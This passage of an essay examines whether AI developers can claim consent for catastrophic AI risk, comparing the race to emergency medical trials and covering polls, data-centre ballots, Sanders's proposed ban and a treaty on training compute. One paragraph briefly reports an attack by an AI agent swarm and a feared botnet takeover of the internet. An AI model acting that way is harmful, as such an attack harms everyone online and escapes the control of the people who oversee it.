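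A limited veto would also need a threshold below which risks need no consent. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, notes that an unqualified right not to be exposed to any risk would have implausible consequences, because people put each other at some risk all the time. Häggström agrees, and wouldn't object to a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of a fatal accident, which is far safer than crossing a street. But according to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, nobody has proposed a credible way to derive such a threshold.

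The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested treating the acceptable risk of extinction as a matter of personal judgment. He calls the highest risk someone would accept for the sake of advanced AI their "Faust parameter". His own is 2%, because he hopes AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström doesn't give his, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying the number to each model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

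Hansson proposes a way to avoid the veto in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but lets others override it if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. In road traffic, for example, drivers endanger each other, but nearly everyone gains from being able to travel.

AI developers could say that their work also benefits the people it endangers. It is harder to call the arrangement equitable. The owners of AI companies would die in a catastrophe along with everybody else, but they make the decisions and will take a much larger share of the profits if things go well.

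### Would a vote be enough?

Häggström proposes replacing individual consent with "democratically legitimate collective consent". He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. He thinks the companies need this consent even if they avoid catastrophe, because their plans would disrupt the whole labour market and transform society anyway. In August 2025 he wrote that no such elections were taking place. AI has since become an election issue in the United States, though Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, describes midterm voters who were mostly reacting to data centres, a separate issue from AI risk.

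Moving from a veto to a majority vote changes whose Faust parameter sets the limit on risk. If everyone knew the true risk, the most cautious person on Earth would set the limit under a universal veto, and the person in the middle would set it under a majority vote. At present the heads of a few companies set it, and Häggström notes that one of them, Amodei, has put the risk at 10 to 25 percent.

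However, a vote doesn't fully answer Hansson. People who vote no and lose still bear a risk that they refused. Losing voters in a democracy routinely have to accept this, partly because they can win the next election and undo the decision. Nobody can undo extinction, so a narrow majority seems a poor basis for risking it.

It is also unclear who should vote. An American election would leave out more than nine in ten of the people at risk. Häggström thinks large-scale interventions in the climate may be the closest analogy to deploying superhuman AI, and Wong discusses the same difficulty for them in *Consenting to Geoengineering*. Such interventions would also affect future generations, who can't consent. Wong reports that philosophers still dispute whether consent by a group has any moral basis. Some have dropped the idea and instead want the decision made by legitimate political institutions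 that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. No existing institution clearly fits this description.

Wong leaves the choice between these views open because he thinks it depends on what kind of democracy a person believes in. Someone who favours direct participation will want people to agree explicitly, while someone who favours government by representatives may accept hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Hypothetical consent is easier to arrange, but it's not obvious why people should be bound by an agreement they never made.

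Hansson also argues that people who have to live with a decision should help work out the alternatives, as well as consenting to a finished proposal. A referendum would not remove this objection. If a company asked the public to choose between its own superintelligence and a careless rival's, even a large majority for the company would not mean much.

Collective consent is therefore closer to authorisation than to the consent a patient gives. That leaves the principle that nobody may impose a catastrophic risk unless institutions that answer to the people exposed have authorised it. This is weaker than the taxi passenger's right to refuse, but the companies don't satisfy it either.

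### Two conditions for building superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on work on superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built "safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in". In their press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the organisers complained that companies were pursuing dangerous technology without "broad public consent".

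The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Center for AI Safety, in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. More than 50,000 people had signed by then.

Neither condition would be enough alone, because most people might not want to live with a system that scientists agreed was safe, or might welcome one that scientists thought dangerous. In ordinary medical research, too, a review board must approve the study and the patient must then agree to join. As in medicine, the burden would fall on those who want to proceed. Developers would have to wait until they had met both conditions, and opponents wouldn't have to prove that anything was dangerous.

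"Buy-in" is vaguer than consent, though, and the organisers did not specify who would measure it or in which countries. A referendum, a law or a good opinion poll might count. In the organisers' own polling, 64% supported the statement and 5% supported the status quo, according to Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The prohibition would also apply only to superintelligence. A company could comply fully and keep releasing stronger models until it reached that threshold, and it may be hard to tell in advance which model would cross it.

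### Have people already agreed?

In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Truthdig, 2026), the philosopher Émile Torres writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked people whether they want these systems, and calls this "a form of tyranny". Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, because if he were an outsider he would wonder why the people at OpenAI got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never created the board. Torres also contrasts Amodei's talk of arming democracies against autocracies with the lack of any democratic decision to build the technology.

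Torres combines the danger of extinction with many other grievances, including junk content online, data centres and surveillance. Companies don't normally need a vote to launch a product that people dislike. The accusation is much stronger if it covers only the catastrophic risks that the companies' own leaders describe. Torres imagines a fertiliser company in Toronto whose chief executive announces that a new compound might detonate and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop the work because of the executive's own estimate, even if they didn't believe the explosion was likely.

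A developer could reply that elected governments are free to stop its work and have mostly chosen not to. That carries some weight in a representative democracy, but a legislature that hasn't acted may not have decided anything. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* (2026) that AI companies had spent more than $185 million to make sure the government did nothing. Most of the people at risk also can't vote in American elections.

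Another reply is that people have agreed by using the products. ChatGPT had 100 million active users within two months of its launch. Philosophers call this argument an appeal to implied consent, which treats people's behaviour in one situation as agreement to something similar. Wong points out that it works only if the risks are comparable and people's values carry over from one situation to the other.

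In 2024, Vox journalist Sigal Samuel rejected the argument that people consent to AI development by using AI systems. Samuel argued that many users know little about the downsides of these systems, so their agreement isn't informed. Some use them because they fear falling behind at work, so their agreement isn't entirely voluntary. Even a willing, well-informed user of one system has not agreed to the larger project of building a machine that surpasses humans in general ability.

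Samuel's last point is the strongest. If social pressure always cancelled consent, hardly anyone could agree to own a phone. But choosing to use a chatbot is not agreeing to the risk of an AI catastrophe, just as a patient who freely takes an aspirin from a hospital has not enrolled in its drug trials. People who have never used a chatbot would also die in such a catastrophe, and the users had no authority to agree for them.

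Samuel also considers the objection that the public knows too little about AI to be worth asking. People don't need to settle technical details to say whether certain kinds of AI should exist at all. Their caution may be reasonable even when experts disagree. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains that, for a non-expert, much of the risk may be that the experts are wrong, a possibility experts often overlook.

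### The emergency as a reason to stop

Some people accept that AI is an emergency and conclude that developers should stop. On December 2, 2026, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency requiring "immediate and bold action". *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026) reports that he planned to cite warnings about humans losing control of the technology, including those of Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Sanders and Amodei therefore agree about much of the danger but disagree about what to do.

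Sanders compared AI with an unsafe toy, which would prompt an investigation, and with a restaurant that makes its customers sick, which the state would shut down. His bill with Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. He wants a halt partly so that the public can be consulted. He said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which announced the bill, that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future".

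The speech had no legal effect. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) points out that only the president can formally declare a national emergency. Even when the president does so, the National Emergencies Act requires the declaration to name the specific legal powers to be used. The bill had not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January.

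Outside the law, too, the right response to an emergency depends on its cause, not only on how close the harm is and how dangerous it is to wait. Doctors start treatment when a patient's heart stops, but if a patient collapses because of a drug dripping into a vein, they stop the drip. Developers who appeal to urgency see their own careful work as the treatment, since they expect the harm to come mainly from less careful people, whereas Sanders sees frontier development in general as the cause of the emergency, like the drip.

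The two sides also have different decisions in mind. A company and a government could agree that the chance of catastrophe is, say, 8% if the company continues, 10% if it stops alone, and 1% if everyone stops. The company would then carry on, while a government able to stop everyone would order a halt. Congress is in between, because it can stop American companies but not Chinese ones. Sanders has called for working with China on AI safety, and his bill would direct the government to seek international agreements.

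Without such agreements, his argument is weaker. He told the Senate that he would "rather be safe than sorry". This assumes that stopping is the safe choice, which the developers deny. A pause would also harm people who hadn't agreed to it, such as patients waiting for treatments that AI might help to discover. Still, Congress could lift a pause that turned out to be a mistake. Lifting it might not restore a lost lead over a rival, but losing that lead would be less bad than extinction, unless the rival then caused the catastrophe.

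*Earned Consent* (Pacaol and Tumulak, 2026) argues that solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, may sometimes go ahead over the objections of states and their citizens. The paper would override a refusal only when the people refusing are primary contributors to the emissions behind the climate crisis, so the severity of the crisis isn't enough on its own. Even if that is right, it gives AI developers very little support, because most of the people who haven't agreed to the risk from AI aren't building it.

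## Whether the people at risk are unable to consent

The emergency research exception covers patients who can't give or refuse consent, and it doesn't allow anyone to override a refusal. A developer who relied on it would have to show that the public is in a similar position to an unconscious patient whom nobody can speak for in time.

Under item (a)(2) of the American rule, subjects must be unable to consent "as a result of their medical condition" (eCFR), it must be impossible to get a representative's consent in time, and there must be no reasonable way to identify the subjects beforehand. Most arguments that the public meets this test are reconstructions.

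### The public as an incapacitated patient

Read literally, the requirement is not met, because the public has no medical condition that prevents it from consenting. A broader reading would cover anything that takes away people's ability to decide, but the public would not meet that either. Cardiac arrest leaves the patient unconscious, while people are at risk from AI because they live on the same planet as the companies building it, which doesn't affect their ability to decide.

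One argument for incapacity is that AI is too hard to understand, but consent doesn't require technical knowledge. In a March 2026 poll of 1,397 American adults, 14% said they knew a great deal about AI, 34% said just some, and 19% said hardly anything (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Few patients in drug trials could explain the pharmacology either. They need to know what might happen to them, roughly how likely it is, and what else they could do. Most adults can understand that a technology might kill everyone, and that experts disagree about how likely this is. Someone who has never heard this lacks information, and the remedy is to tell them. Weighing the risk against the benefits, and against what rivals might do, is harder. Many people would do it badly, but many patients also struggle to weigh statistics about cancer treatment, and doctors still ask for their consent.

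A developer might also say that secrecy prevents consent, because disclosing what its models can do would help rivals or criminals. This is a good reason to withhold a model's weights or a recipe for a pathogen, but not the size of the risk or the evidence for it. Drug companies keep manufacturing secrets while telling patients about side effects. The developer also chooses what to keep secret, so the obstacle lies with the developer and not with the public. And researchers must disclose an emergency trial's plans and risks to the community before it starts, even when they have a waiver of consent. A developer that couldn't disclose its risks would not qualify for the exception or be able to get ordinary consent.

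The number of people at risk doesn't make them unable to consent, even though nobody could ask eight billion people individually. A hospital with ten thousand alert patients has to ask all of them, however expensive that is. Large populations can also answer collectively, as about 640 million people did when they voted in India's 2024 general election. The number of people is a real problem because some of them would refuse. This raises the veto problem, which is about what to do with people's answers rather than whether they can give them.

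The argument works best for children and future people, who can't consent. Parents normally decide for children, including in research. Nobody has legal authority to decide for people who don't exist yet, and waiting wouldn't get an answer from them. But one patient being unconscious doesn't entitle investigators to enroll a conscious patient without asking. If anything, the inability of some people at risk to object is a reason to be more careful in asking those who can.

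### Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can consent

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy takes the argument about complexity further. He argues that nobody can consent to a system that nobody can explain or predict, because not even its developers can say what people would be agreeing to. On this view, better public education wouldn't help much, because the information people would need doesn't exist.

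Yampolskiy set out the premises in two papers. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) presents a proof that even someone who knows the ultimate goals of a smarter-than-human system cannot precisely and consistently predict which specific actions it will take. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that advanced AI systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations the systems could give.

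People can sometimes make an informed choice without being able to predict specific actions. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, but can predict the result well enough to decide whether to bet on it. Consent may need only a fair description of the possible outcomes. For advanced AI, those outcomes range from cures for major diseases to human extinction, and nobody can assign them reliable probabilities.

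People sometimes consent to things that nobody can describe in advance. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* discusses a smaller version of the problem, in which users accept the terms of an AI service that may later change how it works. The article calls this "radical ignorance" and points out that it also exists where people seem able to give informed consent. A plausible example is the first volunteers to take a new drug, who may reasonably agree even after investigators tell them that no human has ever taken it.

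Yampolskiy probably goes too far if he means that consent is impossible in principle, because people can knowingly accept an unknown risk if someone describes it honestly. But volunteers in drug trials have the results of animal studies, can usually stop taking the drug, and risk only their own lives. Agreeing to the creation of a superintelligence would be much closer to accepting a risk with no known limit on everyone's behalf.

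Yampolskiy wants developers to slow or suspend development until they can assure safety, according to UofL News' *Q&A* with him. He doesn't conclude that they may go ahead without asking. In an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that if everyone agreed with him, people would not build general superintelligence and would get the economic and scientific benefits from narrow systems instead.

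A developer that used his premise to justify a waiver would also undermine its own case. The emergency exception requires investigators to know enough about the treatment to expect that it may help. A developer that knows enough to say people will be safer with it at the frontier can give them its reasons and ask what they think. Without that knowledge, it has no basis for claiming to help them.

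### How emergency trials handle partial capacity

Perhaps the public can understand the main risk but not enough of the detail to give fully informed consent. Doctors also meet patients like this. A person having a stroke might understand one sentence about a new drug and shake their head to refuse it, but be unable to follow a ten-minute explanation of the trial.

The US National Institutes of Health sponsored a workshop on such patients, or "edge cases", which led to a series of papers in 2026. The introduction, *Exception from Informed Consent in Emergency Care Research*, notes that the ethical difficulties remain after thirty years of regulation. *Emergency Care Research and Exception from Informed Consent*, also in the series, explains that most experience comes from conditions such as cardiac arrest, in which no patient can consent. It is less clear what to do when some patients and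 relatives can take more part in the decision than others.

The paper opposes any fixed rule about how many patients must be unable to consent before a study can use the exception, and says boards should consider both the individual patients and the population. This helps the developers a little, because a group might still qualify for a waiver even if some of its members can consent. However, the paper also reviews evidence in favour of giving patients and relatives a chance to decline whenever possible, even if they can't give informed consent.

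Sahan, Cowan and Sheehan (2025) argue in *The role of the enrolling clinician in emergency research* that the clinician at the bedside should judge whether to use the exception for each patient, rather than treat it as wholesale permission to enrol everyone in a study, whatever the circumstances. The claim that "the public" can't consent to AI is similarly wholesale, because it treats a well-informed adult, a toddler and a person born in 2090 as equally unable to consent.

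The existing rule makes it easier to refuse than to agree, since a relative who can't consent for a patient can still object. That makes sense in medicine, where a patient who stays out of a trial gets the usual treatment. Applied to AI, the rule suggests that people's objections should count even if most people understand too little to give informed consent. Individuals can't opt out of the risk separately, so they would need a collective way to refuse, such as a legislative vote before a company begins training a much more powerful model. Developers would reply that there is no safe equivalent of the usual treatment if rivals carry on, but that reply concerns the alternatives, not people's capacity to consent.

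### Whether governments could answer in time

Governments are the closest thing the public has to an authorized representative. When they license nuclear power stations, they accept risks on behalf of many people who never consent individually. AI developers can also easily contact governments. Legislatures can take months or years to decide, and the AI race may not allow years, but nobody claims that AI developers have only minutes to act, as the RAMPART paramedics did.

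In the United States, a developer could argue that the public's representative has already given permission. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has pushed back against slowing AI development because he is concerned that China will gain an advantage. But if that is permission, the developer doesn't need an emergency exception, just as investigators who have a daughter's valid signature don't need a waiver. The developer would be relying on a representative's consent, and would have to show that the representative had heard the risks and agreed to them. Opposing a slowdown doesn't show that. In the poll the article describes, 67% of American adults disapproved of Trump's performance on AI. Disapproval doesn't remove a president's authority, but it makes his view weak evidence of what the public wants.

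Trump has no authority to speak for people in Kenya or Peru, and a company in San Francisco doesn't need their governments' permission to train a model. Most of the world's people therefore have no representative with the power to say yes or no. The AI case comes closer to meeting this part of the test than any other. But the exception is for cases where there isn't enough time to get a representative's consent, and here the obstacle is the lack of an institution that could give it. Investigators also have to report their efforts to reach a representative, and no AI company has reported a comparable effort to get an answer from the world's governments.

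People have opinions about who should represent them. In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked Americans who should determine how superhuman AI develops. Their top three choices were, in order, international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. The companies developing the technology came fourth.

### Whether anyone could identify the people beforehand

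Investigators can't ask next year's cardiac arrest patients for consent now, because nobody knows who they will be. But catastrophic risk from AI threatens everyone alive, so the people at risk can already be identified.

If a criminal used AI to start a pandemic that killed a tenth of the population, nobody could have named the victims in advance, so a defender might say that this argument confuses exposure with harm. But a patient enters a trial on receiving the treatment, whether or not it later turns out to be harmful. The equivalent moment for AI is when a developer exposes people to the risk, and the developer exposes everyone.

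It is easier to argue that RAMPART met this requirement than that AI development does. Nearly all the effort of asking people with epilepsy for consent in advance would have been wasted, whereas none of the effort of asking people about AI would be.

The AI race is closer to the FDA's example of a planned operation, in which surgeons can ask patients about a known complication beforehand. AI developers have been writing about catastrophic risk for years, and Anthropic has a policy for the race, which it says hasn't yet reached the point where pausing alone would be dangerous. A company with time to write such a policy also has time to ask people what they would want it to do. Only future people can't be identified, and the argument from incapacity already applied best to them.

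### What polls and local votes show

Pollsters often ask the public about AI, and people answer. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 American adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, as did 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow.

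Some of these people may have had no real opinion and picked an answer because the interviewer wanted one. But when the Pew Research Center offered "not sure" as an option in February, 16% chose it and 63% still said "too quickly", according to *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Only 19% were happy with the pace, and 2% wanted it faster. The surveys took place seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that uncertain people inflated the majority.

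In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. When offered four views about what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

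The polling firm Data for Progress came closest to asking about a specific decision when it polled more than 1,300 likely voters on the pause and the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar had proposed. Common Dreams reported that more than two thirds agreed with the proposal.

These survey answers are neither consent nor refusal. Someone can be very concerned about an operation and still sign the consent form. Similarly, someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want it to continue more slowly, and in Quinnipiac's poll more people chose slowing down than stopping. Informed consent also requires that someone first explain the risks and benefits, which nobody did for the respondents, and their answers were not binding. The wording of the questions also affects the answers. Roser (2026) compares five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and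 finds that many people take a middle answer when they can, as 37% did when Pew asked whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. All five surveys still found more negative views than positive ones.

Americans' views of AI are also unusual. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it polled. Neither these positive feelings nor Americans' worries settle whether people consent to a risk of extinction, but the poll does make it hard to claim that an American majority speaks for everyone at risk.

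Votes are better evidence than polls in one respect, because they have consequences. On November 3, 2026, people in ten American states voted on local restrictions on data centres, which AI companies need. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that 77% of voters overall rejected data centre development. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives.

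Candidates for higher office also took up the issue. In Texas, James Talarico called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, and Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium on building them. Both won, Talarico a seat in the US Senate and Hinojosa the governorship (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). The public in these places was able to organise, decide and get its representatives' attention.

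These voters rejected data centres rather than the risk of an AI catastrophe. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists their concerns as energy bills, land use, local control and the economic effects of AI. Mahoney adds pollution. A town that bans a data centre may avoid the noise and pressure on its electricity supply, but it remains just as exposed to any catastrophe caused by a model that a company trains elsewhere. A vote in favour of a data centre, as in Harwood, does not show that anyone has accepted that exposure either.

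### If the worry is that people will say no

The polls do suggest an awkward reason for developers not to ask the public, since they might not like the answer. *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 81% said safety was more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation and 14% said the reverse. Developers might fear that the public, if asked, would vote to slow down while China kept racing.

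That fear could be well founded, and it is a reason to think that a vote to slow down would be a mistake. The developer is free to tell the voters so, but the fear doesn't show that they can't vote. Calling consent "not feasible" can confuse people who are unable to consent with people who might wrongly refuse, as it arguably did when the US military used the phrase about troops in the Gulf War.

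The medical rule exists for patients who would probably consent if they could speak, and who would otherwise miss a promising treatment only because they are unconscious. Seeking a waiver because people might refuse would contradict that purpose, since the waiver would then override people who can answer instead of covering for those who can't. The rule also requires investigators to look for relatives and to tell patients that they may leave. Both duties give someone a chance to refuse, so they make sense only if the waiver is meant for patients who can't answer. The FDA's reply to the Indian Health Service in 1996 rested on the same distinction.

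Suppose a patient refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons. Even if the doctors are right that the patient will die without it, they can't wait until the patient passes out and then give the transfusion on the grounds that the patient can no longer consent.

Defenders of the race could answer that this patient risks only one life, whereas a public that stopped the careful developers might put everyone in more danger, including the people who wanted them to continue. This is a serious reply, and governments do sometimes override people's refusals to protect others, as when they quarantine a traveller who has been exposed to a deadly infection. But health officials do this under powers that a legislature has given them and that a court can usually review, not by pretending that the traveller is unable to consent. An AI company has no such powers and would have to get them from a government.

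## Whether there is no satisfactory alternative to going ahead

Investigators may not use the emergency exception if doctors already have a good treatment for the patients. Item (a)(1) of the American rule requires that the available treatments be "unproven or unsatisfactory". Without this requirement, a trial could withhold an effective treatment from people who never agreed to go without it. AI developers similarly claim that they have no satisfactory alternative to going ahead, because less careful people would lead the race if they held back.

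The condition concerns the patient's treatment options. A company can't meet it by showing that a competitor is about to test a worse drug for cardiac arrest. The competitor's plans matter to the company, but they don't change which treatments doctors can give the patient. If the competitor's trial is dangerous, that trial's review board should reject it.

No such review board can reject a dangerous AI project, and a careless rival's system could harm everyone. Rivals' actions therefore affect the risks people face, and a developer can fairly take them into account. But an agreement among companies, a law or a treaty might also protect the people at risk, though no company can bring these about alone. Whether the developer has no satisfactory alternative depends largely on whether such options count as available.

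### The PolyHeme trial

A dispute over the blood substitute PolyHeme concerned which treatments were available, and when. Northfield Laboratories, an American company, made PolyHeme from expired donated blood for people who were bleeding to death. Ambulances generally carried no blood, so paramedics gave crystalloid, essentially salt water, which helps to restore blood pressure but doesn't carry oxygen as blood does. The standard treatment at the roadside was therefore plainly unsatisfactory.

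Northfield's final trial enrolled 714 injured patients at 29 American trauma centres under the emergency exception. The review *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier: what we have learned and where we are heading?* describes the design. Patients qualified if their systolic blood pressure was 90 mmHg or lower, and paramedics gave them either PolyHeme or crystalloid at random. Once the crystalloid patients reached hospital, doctors gave them blood as needed. The PolyHeme patients stayed on PolyHeme for up to 12 hours after the injury, and received blood in that time only if they had already used six units of the substitute.

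The median patient reached hospital in 26 minutes. Arrival ended the shortage of blood that justified the waiver, but the experiment could continue for another eleven and a half hours.

In a 2006 open letter to review boards, the bioethicists Kenneth Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson argued that the hospital phase failed the rule because blood, the standard treatment for severe bleeding, was available there. They held that the waiver lapsed when the patient reached the hospital. *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carriers: evolution, translational applications and clinical considerations* notes that other critics agreed, arguing that in general a patient is entitled to a standard treatment that is available.

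The trial's defenders answered that stored blood does harm too. Transfusing several units soon after an injury may contribute to inflammation and organ failure, and a substitute might avoid this. The scientific purpose of the 12-hour phase was to imitate a battlefield or a remote area with no blood supply. Northfield could also point out that the FDA and the hospitals' review boards had approved the protocol.

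The worry about stored blood was a good reason to compare it with PolyHeme in patients who had agreed to take part. But it doesn't show that blood was unsatisfactory, because the same hospitals kept giving it to bleeding patients outside the trial. The argument about battlefields practically amounts to accepting the objection, since investigators only need to imitate a shortage of blood when there isn't one. A soldier far from a blood bank might benefit from the results, but the exception requires a benefit to the patient in the trial. The boards' approvals don't settle the question, because the letter disputed whether the boards should have given them.

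Thirty days after injury, 13.4% of the PolyHeme group and 9.6% of the control group had died, a difference of about a dozen people. In 2009 the investigators reported that this difference was not statistically significant, but the trial did not meet its target for ruling out that PolyHeme was unacceptably worse. In May 2009 the FDA refused to approve PolyHeme, and Northfield filed for bankruptcy, according to *Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers: Where Are We Now in 2023?* The death rates don't settle the ethical dispute, because Kipnis and colleagues would have had the same objection if PolyHeme had saved lives. The difference may also be due to chance, and the rates don't separate the effect of the ambulance phase from that of the hospital phase.

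A later trial, PAMPer, avoided the problem by limiting its experiment to the journey to the hospital. From 2014 to 2017, it gave plasma to injured patients during air transport, also without prior consent. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* explains that the investigators changed nothing else about the patients' treatment, before or after arrival. Mortality was 9.8 percentage points lower with plasma. So investigators could learn something important about emergency treatment without denying anyone blood at the hospital.

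An emergency exception ends when a satisfactory alternative becomes available, even if the experiment isn't finished. A developer that justifies racing by the lack of an agreement would therefore have to keep checking whether a workable agreement existed, and stop relying on that justification once one did.

### Stopping alone, or building something narrower

Some of the developers' firmest opponents agree with them that a lone pause wouldn't be enough. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, propose a treaty to halt the work until it can be made safe, which could take decades. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody else did,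 the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

A six-month pause may still be useful. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two of safety research before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. An American pause would provide a quarter to a half of that time, but it would use up the country's whole lead. A single company that stopped would probably gain less time, since its closest rivals are in the same country and wouldn't have to stop.

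A company could also give up general-purpose systems and build narrow ones, such as systems that drive cars or help design drugs. This would preserve some of the benefits of AI, and the treaty proposal explicitly exempts such work. But it has the same weakness as a lone pause, because other companies could keep building general systems. Narrower AI is therefore a satisfactory alternative only if something else restrains those companies.

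### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He was worried about AI's growing role in its own development and about the attack by OpenAI's swarm of agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet.

His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

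1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.
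2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

The first step matters most for the argument about alternatives. Companies that can't see inside each other's laboratories have a reason to assume the worst, and embedded evaluators could tell them whether a rival had slowed down. But Amodei says that pacing does not mean stopping training or technical progress, so the plan would not satisfy people who reject the risk altogether.

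Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all posted that they agreed on the need for a slower pace (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). We would expect the parties to a collective action problem to say this. Their agreement makes it harder for any of them to claim that the others would refuse a deal. But posting a message is easy, and it doesn't show that any of them would accept limits that hurt them.

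Two weeks later, on September 29, the White House obtained a voluntary safety agreement, the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia (*Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Evidently the main American developers can sign a common document quickly when the government asks them to. This makes it hard to argue that these companies can't coordinate, although the agreement doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

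### How a treaty could work

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones, so Scher and colleagues want a treaty led by both countries. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that could later admit others. The treaty would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model and what research they may do.

The computing limits are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips carry out during training. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could not train new models on that scale, but people could keep using existing ones.

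To enforce these limits, governments would first have to find the chips. Their intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would combine sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. They would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies can make them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the owners were training new models or only running existing ones. At first the inspectors would need to be on site, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking.

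The limit of 16 chips makes sense alongside the limits on training. If each chip managed 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower training threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. Somebody could still cheat with unmonitored chips, but they would have to train slowly or secretly link many small groups of chips together.

Limits on computing power would not be enough on their own, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP would produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁴ does now. Eventually people could train dangerous models on home computers, and governments would have to monitor those too or give up on the limits.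 The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Members of the treaty would refuse to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside it. If someone openly tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. That wording leaves room for sabotage or force, so the treaty carries its own risks, including for countries that never agreed to it.

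### Objections to the treaty

One objection is that a government able to track chips and question researchers could use the same powers against its opponents. Scher and colleagues admit this danger but reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They are probably right about which outcome would be worse. But the government would certainly gain these new powers, in order to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen.

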